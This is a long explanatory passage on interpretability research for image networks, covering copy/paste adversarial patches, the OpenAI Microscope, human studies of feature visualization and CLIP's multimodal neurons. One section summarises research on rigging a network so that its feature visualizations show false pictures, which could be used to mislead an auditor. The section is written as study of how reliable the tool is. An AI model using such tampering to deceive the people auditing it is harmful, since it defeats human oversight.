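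Carter and colleagues expected a different approach to be better for finding such patches systematically. Later researchers use the term "copy/paste attack" for inserting one natural image into another to cause an unexpected misclassification. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) found candidates by optimizing artificial patches and having people look for natural objects that resemble them. For one pair of very similar classes, Indian and African elephants, the paper found no evidence that feature visualization could suggest a useful object.

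Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022). Their program first optimizes several artificial patches that make the network mistake one class for another, the target. It then looks through about 265,000 natural images for those that produce similar activations late in the network. It discards any image for which the network ranks the target among its top ten classes, so that it doesn't, for example, simply paste a shark into a photograph of a whale when the target is a shark. Finally, it tries the 300 closest matches on 50 photographs and keeps the ten best.

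On ResNet18, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the program found working patches for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of, including the three from the atlas article. In most cases it found similar objects. The mistakes that Carter and colleagues found are therefore not unique to InceptionV1, though they may still depend on ImageNet.

Casper and colleagues then attacked each of the 1,000 classes, using as targets the five classes that the network most readily confused with it. Of the 50,000 patches of unrelated objects that the program kept, 6.9% changed the answer in at least half of the photographs. The researchers also tested patches cut from images of the target class itself, and 10.4% of those did the same. Their measure subtracts the cases in which the network already chose the target class before the patch was added, so it is stricter than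 a simple count of changed answers.

Similar classes were much easier to attack than dissimilar ones. When the researchers tried to turn clothing into traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked in at least half of the photographs. Snorkelers and scuba divers, whales and sharks, and frying pans and woks are similar pairs, so they were favourable choices for an attack.

The search also found both kinds of mistake described in the atlas article. The network classifies envelopes as cartons when a cat is present, which Casper and colleagues attributed to bias in the dataset. The network also treats black-and-white birds like killer whales, presumably because it represents the two similarly.

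Another way to automate the search is to ask a language model for likely cues. In *SpurLens* (2025), GPT-4 proposed 32 cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes, for testing models that take both images and text. For "great white shark", the strongest cue was a boat, the ocean or fish, depending on the model. These are all things one might expect to see near a shark. Looking inside the network has an advantage in finding less obvious cues, such as a baseball, which a language model would probably not propose.

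Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, examined a vision transformer without starting from a list of cues. They trained a second network to reproduce part of the transformer's computation using a few features at a time, then used its weights to estimate how strongly one feature influences another. Their method flags a feature as a shortcut if it strongly influences a class but rarely occurs in photographs of that class. It flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". The paper shows only these two classes, and earlier work had already found both shortcuts. The method could also miss noodles as a shortcut for "wok". If noodles are common in photographs of woks, it would classify them as a causal feature, unless the photographs used for the check came from a less biased source.

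A study of skin cancer comes closest to the original experiment, in which researchers read a cue from inside a model and then changed the image. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on a version of CLIP for skin lesions to distinguish melanoma from other lesions. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's image vectors into components, and estimated each component's contribution with much the same attribution method as in the atlases. Two of the most influential components responded to red or pink backgrounds and counted as evidence against melanoma.

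Dreyer and colleagues tested this by making the images redder. The probe's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions, as expected if redness pushes the probe towards answering "not melanoma". They then trained a new probe after adding random amounts of the red component to the image vectors, which made redness a less useful clue. With this probe, the same change in colour lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

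## The OpenAI Microscope and the reliability of its images

Carter and colleagues could check their reading of an atlas by editing photographs and seeing whether the network's output changed. Most claims about neurons rest only on a researcher's description of what a neuron's pictures seem to have in common. In April 2020 OpenAI published the OpenAI Microscope, an online catalogue of such pictures for the neurons of several well-known image networks, so that other people could examine the same evidence. Later that year a group in Tübingen published its first measurements of how much people learn from looking at these kinds of pictures.

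### What the catalogue contained

The Microscope covered a small number of networks in detail. OpenAI compared them to biology's model organisms, the few species that many laboratories study. Its release post gives the number of networks as eight in one place and nine in another. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) and InfoQ reported eight, while VentureBeat reported nine. None of these accounts lists all the networks, so the correct number remains unclear. VentureBeat named three: InceptionV1, ResNet v2 and AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. In March 2021 OpenAI added RN50x4, one of the convolutional versions of CLIP.

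Visitors chose a "location", the part of a network they wanted to see, and a "technique", the equivalent of a microscope's lens. For a single neuron, the main technique was feature visualization. The site also offered DeepDream images and dataset examples cropped to the part of the image that excited the neuron. Synthetic tuning curves, an idea from neuroscience, plotted how strongly a neuron responded to a series of artificial test patterns.

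All the visualizations came from Lucid, an open-source library that OpenAI helped maintain, which runs the procedure from *Feature Visualization*. Anyone could therefore have made the same pictures, but visualizing a whole network can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. OpenAI hoped that sharing the results would keep the field open to people without that much computing power. According to VentureBeat, the collection held millions of images, under a licence that allowed reuse.

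The catalogue also saved time for researchers who had the hardware, since they could look up a neuron in seconds instead of spending minutes visualizing it. OpenAI called this speed essential to its discovery of high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond where a finely textured area meets a smooth one. The only evidence for this is OpenAI's account, but it is plausible because nobody expected these neurons, and someone browsing hundreds of pictures can find a feature they would not have thought to search for.

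### Checking a claim about a car detector

The remaining reason for building the Microscope was to give researchers a shared reference when they disagreed. OpenAI gave the example of one researcher telling another that neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 is a car detector, built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237) in the previous layer. Because each neuron on the site had its own link, a sceptical colleague could open the three pages and check whether the pictures show cars, wheels and windows, and whether any of the dataset examples fail to fit. The links also made clear which neurons the claim was about. OpenAI joked that there were five versions of InceptionV1 to confuse, and neuron 447 in one need not resemble neuron 447 in another.

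The pictures can support only part of the claim, however. They may show that 4b:373 responds to wheels, but the claim that 4c:447 is "built from" wheel and window detectors is about the weights between the neurons. If it is right, the weights from those detectors to 4c:447 should be strongly positive. *Zoom In* linked to separate pages on the weights of 4c:447 and 4b:237 so that readers could check them.

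### What does its job now

OpenAI's release post still linked to the Microscope in August 2026, but the link doesn't prove that the site works, and OpenAI appears not to have said publicly whether it still maintains it. This matters because the project's main value, according to the site's text as quoted by VentureBeat, was to provide "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison.

Other people have rebuilt the part of the Microscope that covers InceptionV1. An interactive playground by Youngjin Shin applies the method of *Feature Visualization* to more than 1,500 units. Another tool shows a neuron's optimized image beside the ten ImageNet photographs that activate it most, with a crop of the region in each photograph that causes the activation.

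The nearest equivalents for language models are feature browsers such as Neuronpedia. These mostly catalogue the directions that sparse autoencoders find, rather than single neurons, and they show passages of text instead of the Microscope's pictures. OpenInterp, a newer platform that publishes sparse autoencoders for the language model Qwen3.6, calls itself "the microscope" and Neuronpedia "the encyclopedia".

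A person using a browser like the Microscope still has to look at each page and decide what the neuron does. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to do this for the language model GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a description of each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on pieces of text. The description's score depended on how well the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Most of these neurons were not very interesting, and people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

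#### How stable are automatic labels?

For image networks, labelling programs usually choose from a fixed list of concepts. Network Dissection uses images in which people have outlined and labelled objects, and compares those outlines with the regions where a neuron responds. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to judge which words fit the images that activate the neuron. Both methods need a collection of images, called the probing dataset, to show the network. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) examined how much the labels depend on this dataset in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. When they varied its size between 100 and 50,000 images, CLIP-Dissect's labels for one neuron included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

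To measure this instability, Yan and colleagues drew 100 random samples from one probing dataset. Each sample was as large as the original, but some images appeared in it several times and others not at all. They labelled every neuron once per sample and recorded how often its most common label came up. The averages varied widely between networks:

| Labelling method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | ConvNeXt-Base (convolutional) |
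|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

Network Dissection was more stable than the other method on two of the networks and much less stable on the third. On ConvNeXt-Base, covering 90% of the samples took an average of seven different labels per neuron.

Rare concepts are a particular problem. A common score for a label is the AUROC, the probability that an image containing the concept excites the neuron more than an image without it. Yan and colleagues give a limit on the error of this estimate, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

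√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

Here n is the number of probing images and ρ is the share of them that contain the concept. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.01 if half the images contain the concept and about 0.19 if only one in 1,000 does. An AUROC of 0.5 means the neuron's response is unrelated to the concept and 1 means a perfect match, so an error of 0.19 could easily rank the wrong label first.

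A stable label can still be wrong, because a program may make the same mistake on all 100 samples. Yan and colleagues also describe a method that produces a short list of labels containing the right one with a guaranteed probability. The guarantee assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and fits the neuron better than any other by a clear margin, but a polysemantic neuron such as 4e:55 has no such concept.

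### Photographs against optimized images

Someone who understands a neuron should be able to predict which of two new photographs will excite it more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) based a test on this idea in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used InceptionV1, along with optimized images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, like those on the Microscope.

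In the main version, participants saw nine reference images that strongly excite a neuron and nine that excite it least. The reference images were either all optimized or all photographs from ImageNet. Participants then had to choose which of two new photographs strongly excites the neuron.

With optimized images, the ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Participants reached 92% with the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. They were also more confident with the photographs and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap widened to 91% with photographs against 72% with optimized images.

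Expertise made no significant difference, so the optimized images were not simply too technical for lay people. Participants did slightly better on hand-picked neurons than on random ones, but this difference was not significant either. That result gave little support to critics' suspicion that published feature visualizations look clear because researchers pick the best ones.

Feature visualizations do carry information about a neuron, but the photographs on a Microscope page would have helped more with this task. The test arguably favours photographs, because the two images to choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want explanations of how a network handles natural images. They also acknowledged that they had made the task as easy as possible by choosing photographs from opposite ends of the neuron's range, so 82% is closer to a best case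 than to a typical one.

### Are larger networks easier to read?

InceptionV1 was six years old when the Microscope opened, and newer networks might have neurons that are easier to understand. A larger network, for example, could have enough neurons to give each feature its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave more than 1,900 people online the same kind of choice. They collected over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons in nine networks, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were versions of CLIP, one convolutional and one a vision transformer, but neither was RN50x4.

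None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With photographs as reference images, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Photographs again worked better than optimized images wherever Zimmermann and colleagues tested both. They made no optimized images for the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method. Researchers had refined feature visualization mostly on InceptionV1, which may have put the other networks at a disadvantage. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network but could not revisit every choice.

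The later layers of the two CLIP models were clearly easier to interpret than their early layers, while this trend was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret but early layers harder.

The researchers also made the task slightly harder for a ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart. They replaced the most extreme photographs that participants chose between with somewhat less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and came close to chance when they were optimized images. People had learned to recognize what activates a neuron most, but this told them little about its ordinary behaviour. The top dataset examples on a Microscope page have the same weakness because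 they come from the extreme end of the neuron's activations.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the extreme images. They took this as a sign that the harder photographs tested the same behaviour. But a polysemantic neuron could also produce a smooth curve, because photographs that activate it for different reasons could produce overlapping ranges of activation.

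#### A flaw in the test

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed that participants can score above chance on this test without understanding the neuron. They kept the nine photographs from the bottom of the ranking but replaced the nine that most excited the neuron with photographs from the middle, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. Accuracy was still 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Participants could apparently eliminate the photograph that looked like the bottom nine and choose the other.

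Since this shortcut helps more with some networks than others, the raw scores are not comparable. Zimmermann and colleagues had found ResNet-50 slightly easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, with scores of 83% and 80%. The order reversed when Colin and colleagues measured each network from its own baseline. ViT-B/32 scored 27 points above its baseline, and ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own.

This criticism weakens the ranking of networks more than it weakens the advantage of photographs over optimized images. Borowski and colleagues also ran a version with a single strongly exciting reference image and none from the other extreme, so participants could not answer by elimination. Participants still scored higher with a photograph (73%) than with an optimized image (about 65%).

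Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. Participants studied an optimized image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in each photograph. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers, and the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

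CLIP scored 79.7 on the clicking task, where chance is 50 and a perfect click is 100, while a transformer of the same size trained on labelled ImageNet photographs scored 86. Participants' descriptions of the same feature were also less similar for CLIP, averaging 0.440 against 0.519 for the ImageNet transformer. A viewer's feeling of having understood a feature is a poor test of whether they have. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the network whose features Fel and colleagues mapped, but it scored only 71 on the clicking task.

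The study uses a better method and supports the main conclusion of 2023 that more capable networks are not automatically easier to interpret. Accuracy on standard tasks did not predict the scores, although six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Features that were active in a small, well-defined part of the image were much easier to understand, and networks with more such features scored higher. Because participants saw the optimized image together with the photographs and maps, the results do not show how much feature visualization contributed.

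### Making a neuron's picture lie

The human tests assume that an optimized image at least shows something the neuron responds to in normal use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which it does not. They started with InceptionV1 and two neurons in its last layer, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. They then trained a small classifier, E, whose output is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image in the course of optimization. This is an easy distinction, because optimization starts from noise and never arrives at anything like a photograph, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. A new neuron, A, combines the three in a way that amounts to

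A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, which pushes the first term down to zero and leaves A equal to F. For an optimized image, E is 0, so the second term vanishes and A equals D. In normal use, A responds to feathers and ignores donuts, but anyone who runs feature visualization on it will get a picture of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit throughout the last layer, so that each neuron displayed another neuron's picture. With a small change they could make neurons display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

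Another method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually excite a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the optimized images for all 512 neurons nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Both tricks require access to the network's weights. Geirhos and colleagues imagined a company using them to hide something from a regulator who audits models with feature visualization, though they did not know whether this would ever be realistic. Tampering is not a serious worry for the public networks in the Microscope, but even an untampered network might treat the two kinds of image differently.

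Geirhos and colleagues compared which neurons optimized images and photographs activate in each layer. If an optimized image of a cat shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same neurons as a photograph of a cat. As a benchmark, they used the similarity between two photographs of the same class. The optimized images were less similar to photographs than this, and the network processed them largely along different paths. The researchers concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. They also proved that no one can guarantee its reliability without knowing something else about the network.

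That conclusion can be true alongside the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured. An optimized image can contain a pattern that also excites the neuron in photographs, which is enough to help people choose between them, even if the network computes the activation differently for the two kinds of image. The optimized image is then a clue to what the neuron responds to but a poor guide to how the network computes the response. Geirhos and colleagues still considered feature visualization a useful tool.

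### The case for keeping the pictures

The Clarity researchers do not seem to have answered these studies directly, but some of their earlier work anticipates the criticism. *Feature Visualization* warned that the method would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself. *Curve detectors* (2020) acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether networks consist of meaningful features at all, and responded by studying one family of neurons in depth. As *Zoom In* shows, the case for curve detectors also draws on artificial curves, rotated photographs and the weights, so it would still hold if the optimized images turned out to be unreliable. This is a better defence of careful work on a few neurons than of a catalogue like the Microscope, where most visitors look at a page for a few seconds.

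Another defence is that participants in the human tests can use photographs to make good predictions even when they misunderstand what a neuron detects. If a dog neuron's top photographs all show dogs on lawns, a participant who mistakes it for a grass neuron will still choose the right photograph most of the time.

In 2021, Zimmermann and several of the same colleagues addressed this point with a new version of the test, which shows the same photograph twice with a different part hidden each time. Participants have to say which version excites the neuron more, so they need to know which part of the image matters. This task should have favoured feature visualizations. As Zimmermann and colleagues later summarized the result, the visualizations helped, but no more than photographs did.

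These critical studies come largely from one group of researchers and tested one style of feature visualization. Other groups have since tried to improve the images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports testing MACO, a method designed for deeper networks, on 174 participants with the same hidden-part design. Both the visualization method and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly, so the older method may account for some of the weakness found in the earlier studies.

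*VITAL* (2025) goes further and steers the optimized image towards the statistics of real images. In a study, 58 participants rated how well the images matched a word or a set of photographs, and also described the images without any hint. *VITAL* reports a lead of more than 0.2 in the median similarity score for these descriptions, and its images also did best in a simple choice task like the one from 2020. As with earlier methods that push images to look natural, this steering makes it harder to tell what in the image comes from the neuron.

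## The Spider-Man neuron and other multimodal neurons in CLIP

Most of the InceptionV1 neurons described so far respond to things that look alike, such as different kinds of fur. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that CLIP also has neurons that respond to things that share a subject but look nothing alike. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the first one while looking through dataset examples and called it the Spider-Man neuron.

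The article's main example is neuron 244 in the penultimate layer of RN50x4. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, to spider-shaped icons, and to images of the word "spider". All of these reach CLIP's image encoder as pixels. When Goh and colleagues call the neuron multimodal, they mean that it responds to writing inside a picture as well as to the thing itself. They set it beside a neuron recorded in a human brain and a face detector from InceptionV1:

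| Kind of image | Human "Halle Berry" neuron | CLIP neuron 244 | InceptionV1 neuron 483 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | The actress, including in costume | Spiders, Spider-Man in costume | People's faces |
| Drawings | Sketches of her | Drawings of Spider-Man, spider icons | No significant response to drawn faces |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and some others | No significant response |

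The InceptionV1 column covers only one neuron, so it doesn't rule out multimodal neurons elsewhere in that older network. Goh and colleagues acknowledged that earlier models may contain undiscovered ones. They found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, regardless of its size.

### The neuron in the human brain

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded individual neurons in eight epilepsy patients through electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus. Doctors had implanted the electrodes to find where the patients' seizures began. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, buildings and objects. Later, the patient saw three to eight different views of each person or thing that had excited a neuron.

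The researchers recorded 993 units, about a third of them single neurons and the rest small groups of neurons whose signals they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different views of the same person, building, animal or object. Eight responded to an individual and to that individual's written name, but to no other name. The most famous unit, in one patient's hippocampus, responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, the letters of her name, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman. It did not respond to other pictures of Catwoman.

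Neuron 244 in CLIP differs from the human neuron, which responded to the actress but not to someone else in the costume. The CLIP neuron responds to both Spider-Man and spiders, which are different things that share a name and a motif.

Human neurons are not perfectly selective either. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018) recounts that a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, and that a "Luke Skywalker" neuron also fired for Yoda. Goh and colleagues found a similar Star Wars neuron in CLIP. They found no neuron for Aniston, but they did find one for *Friends* that fires for her.

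Some human neurons also respond to sound. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes one from a 2009 study that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. The nearest equivalent in CLIP is the match between an image and a caption in the text encoder. Goh and colleagues considered that match less interesting than reading words in pictures, because CLIP is trained directly to match images with captions.

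### Topics rather than grandmothers

Neuroscientists call a neuron that responds only to one complex thing a "grandmother cell". According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the term goes back to Jerome Lettvin, who in the 1960s imagined a cell that responds to the sight of one's grandmother. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found any such cells, because some of their units responded to more than one person and in half an hour they could test only a tiny fraction of possible images. They also reasoned that each cell probably responds to several things, since they would otherwise have been very unlikely to find the right picture for so many cells.

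Goh and colleagues rejected the term for CLIP because the neurons also fire for associated things. A Barack Obama neuron responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron responds to pictures of breakfast. They were also wary of "concept neuron", a term some neuroscientists use, because it might encourage people to read too much into an artificial neuron. They preferred to think of these neurons as a visual version of the topic features in language models. A topic feature responds more strongly the more a text is about a subject, and it also responds to related words.

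This description is more modest and fits the evidence better, because a spider topic can include both Spider-Man and a garden spider, while a "concept of Spider-Man" should exclude the garden spider. It also changes how to interpret weak responses, such as the one to breakfast, which would be an error if the neuron stood for a single concept. If it stands for a topic, breakfast is further from the centre of that topic.

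### Where the comparison breaks down

OpenAI suggested that the discovery pointed to abstraction as a mechanism shared by artificial and natural vision. This is doubtful because the human neurons are in the medial temporal lobe, which is best known for its role in memory. Quian Quiroga and colleagues noted that patients who lose parts of it on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. Goh and colleagues quoted Quian Quiroga on the transformation from visual shapes to "conceptual information", but explained in a note that they had left out his words about memory as less relevant, although those words matter a great deal to the comparison with CLIP.

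In their review *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe such neurons as building blocks of episodic memory, the memory of personal experiences. Once a person has learned to associate something new with what a neuron already responds to, the neuron can quickly start responding to the new thing too. CLIP's weights do not change after training, so showing it a picture of two people together does not alter what its neurons respond to.

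Human concept cells can also fire without any picture. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, had 17 patients memorize short picture stories and recall them in order. They counted a unit as a concept cell only if it responded to exactly one of the pictures shown and also to that picture's written name. Of the 314 units that met the first condition, 86 met the second. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the five seconds before the matching picture appeared, while the patient was trying to remember it. CLIP's image neurons have no counterpart to recall because they only respond to the images they receive.

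Researchers still disagree about what the human neurons encode. Arruda and Quian Quiroga dispute a recent proposal that some of these responses reflect visual similarity between faces. They object that the study behind it showed each picture only once, used a weak criterion for a response, and found responses that came too late to be part of visual perception. They give the example of a neuron that fired for Mr. T, including his written name, and for Dolph Lundgren, but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. Visual similarity cannot easily explain a response to a written name, in the brain or in CLIP.

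In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022), Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues tested the likeness more directly. They used brain scans of five people who had viewed 50 images. They measured how different each brain region's responses were to every pair of images, did the same for each artificial network, and then measured how well the two sets of differences agreed. As a group, networks trained on more than one kind of data matched the hippocampus better than purely visual or purely linguistic networks did.

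However, the difference between CLIP and an ordinary ResNet was not significant. The hippocampal signal was also too unreliable to use until the researchers restricted it to the 30 most responsive points in the scan. A scanner averages over many neurons, and Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that neighbouring cells in this region usually respond to unrelated things. The study therefore gives some support for a similarity between whole patterns of activity, but it cannot show that individual neurons in CLIP work like concept cells.

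### How to see more than one side of a neuron

Goh and colleagues labeled CLIP's neurons using dataset examples, feature visualizations, and the neurons' responses to written words. To measure these responses, they made images of English words, ran them through the image encoder, and recorded which words activated each neuron most. A yellow neuron, for instance, responds to the written words "banana" and "lemon" as well as "yellow".

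The same word images can show how CLIP represents a word across a whole layer. The researchers took the activation vector for each word and subtracted the average over many words, which removes what all images of black text on a white background have in common. Words with similar vectors then tend to be related in meaning. The nearest neighbours of "Jesus" include "Christ", "God" and "Bible", and those of "xbox" include "Gaming" and "Nintendo". But spelling still has an influence, since "xbox" is also close to "Box", and "France" is close to "Francis" as well as "Paris".

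Feature visualization was harder to apply, because optimizing an image for the Spider-Man neuron may produce a jumble of costume, spider legs and letters, or only one of these. Each kind of image that excites the neuron is a facet, and the ordinary method does not control which facets appear. Earlier researchers had started the optimization from varied photographs or, as in *Feature Visualization*, rewarded a set of images for differing from one another.

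Goh's faceted feature visualization steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as text, faces, logos, architecture or nature. The researchers first collect images that fit the theme. They then train a linear probe on one of the network's lower layers to distinguish these images from ordinary ones. Finally they search for the image x that maximizes

f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g is the part of the network up to the lower layer, so g(x) is the list of activations the image produces there. The function f is the rest of the computation, up to the neuron of interest. The first term, f(g(x)), is therefore the neuron's activation, the target of ordinary feature visualization.

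The second term adds the theme. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) gives the rate at which the neuron's activation rises with each lower-layer activation. Multiplying the gradient entry by entry with the lower-layer activations, written g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)), estimates how much each of them contributes to the neuron, just as attribution estimates contributions to a class. The probe's weights, w, are positive for lower-layer features typical of the theme and negative for features that are evidence against it, so the dot product with w rewards an image if the neuron responds to it because of features that fit the theme.

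A simpler formula would add w · g(x) and leave out the gradient. Suppose the theme is text and an image excites two detectors for letter shapes, with activations of 2 and 4. Both have a probe weight of 1, but only the first affects the Spider-Man neuron, with a gradient of 0.5. The simpler formula adds 2 + 4 = 6, mostly from the detector that doesn't affect the neuron. The researchers' formula adds 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0 = 1, all from the first detector. Goh and colleagues reported that their formula gave far better images, and suggested that the gradient filters out irrelevant features.

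They gave no measurements of this improvement. The second term pushes every image towards the theme, so a face in an image made with the face theme is weak evidence that the neuron normally responds to faces. The image is more useful for showing what kind of face, if any, excites the neuron. For an emotion neuron, the faces may be smiling, crying or shocked. Confirming that the neuron responds to the theme at all requires dataset examples and word images.

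### The neuron families

Goh and colleagues examined neurons in the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models and sorted a selection by hand into families. They labelled each neuron after looking at hundreds of images that activate it. They studied the neurons for people, emotions and regions of the world most closely. Other neurons respond to religions, holidays, brands, fictional universes, art styles, colours, or times such as a season or an era. Some seem to respond to a certain number of similar things, and one responds to signs that someone has digitally altered an image.

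Some neurons in CLIP are less abstract. One typographic neuron responds to words ending in "-ing", and its activation falls roughly with the number of letters that would have to change to produce that ending. It also responds to different fonts and rotated text. The researchers suspected that such neurons help CLIP represent words it cannot fully read.

Selected examples cannot show how common the clear cases are, so the researchers also classified a sample of 50 neurons from this layer. They judged 38 (76%) to be interpretable and another 9 (18%) to be polysemantic with facets that made sense individually. They could not yet interpret the other 3 (6%).

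The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 64% to 88%. RN50x4 has about 2,560 neurons in this layer, so the interval corresponds to about 1,640 to 2,250 interpretable neurons. This supports the claim that most neurons in the layer looked interpretable to the researchers. The estimates for the smaller categories are much less certain. Three of the 50 sampled neurons were uninterpretable, so the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%.

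The interval also accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the sample was random and that every neuron was classified correctly, but the people who proposed the interpretations also judged them. A neuron can seem clear to someone who cannot predict what it will do. Colin and colleagues later found that participants were confident in descriptions of features they located poorly. A stronger test would have had other people predict the neurons' responses to new images. Zimmermann and colleagues ran a similar test on two other versions of CLIP and found them no easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

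### The Donald Trump neuron

CLIP has neurons for only a few of the people it recognizes, and represents most of the others through combinations of neurons. People with their own neuron tend to appear often in the training data and to provoke strong reactions. A Jesus Christ neuron responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings and the written name. A Hitler neuron responds to his face and to Nazi symbols, but also to loosely related things such as German food. The people who get a neuron vary from model to model, and Donald Trump was the only person whose neuron Goh and colleagues found in every CLIP model. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and the researchers guessed that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

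The Trump neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Donald Trump, and to political messages such as "Make America Great Again" on hats. To find out what it responds to at ordinary levels of activation, the researchers divided its range into equal steps, from most strongly inhibited to most strongly excited. They searched for a fixed number of images in each step, checking millions to fill the extremes. A person then sorted the resulting 650 or so images into categories without seeing how strongly each had excited the neuron, which prevented them from favouring "Trump" for the images that were supposed to show him.

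More than 90% of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. (Activations do not follow a bell curve, so values this high are less rare than they would be if they did.) The neuron fires less strongly for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. To compare people more directly, the researchers collected photographs of public figures speaking at a microphone and took the neuron's median activation for each person. They interpreted the differences as varying degrees of association with Trump, whose own median was the highest.

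Images of Martin Luther King Jr., rainbow flags, the rapper Eminem and the video game *Fortnite* produce negative activations. The labelled set included only four images related to black or gay rights, so the researchers also searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each term without looking at their activations beforehand. Most of these images produced activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols such as the rainbow flag produced the most negative activations, while a picture of teenagers raising their fists reached only −2.5.

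These negative values are measured before the step that replaces negative activations with zero. They show that such images count as evidence against the neuron's topic, but the neuron passes the same zero to later steps whether the value was −3 or −6. The values alone therefore do not show that CLIP treats images of civil rights as the opposite of Trump when it matches pictures with captions.

#### Precision without recall

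A plot of image categories at each activation level measures precision, the share of images exciting a neuron that belong to its supposed topic. It gives little information about recall, the share of images on the topic that excite the neuron. If a dataset contains 10,000 images of Trump and a neuron responds strongly to only 1,000 of them, every image at the top of the neuron's activation range could still show Trump. Precision there would then be 100%, but recall would be 10%.

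The other 9,000 would hardly show up in the plot. Their activations would be near zero, like those of most images, and they would make up less than one in 1,000 of the images at that level, so a sample of a few dozen would probably contain none of them. Goh and colleagues recognized this problem, and the comparison of public figures partly addresses it because it starts with pictures of a person and then measures the activation. But it used clear photographs from an image search, so it cannot show how often the neuron fails to respond to Trump when he is in a crowd or seen from behind.

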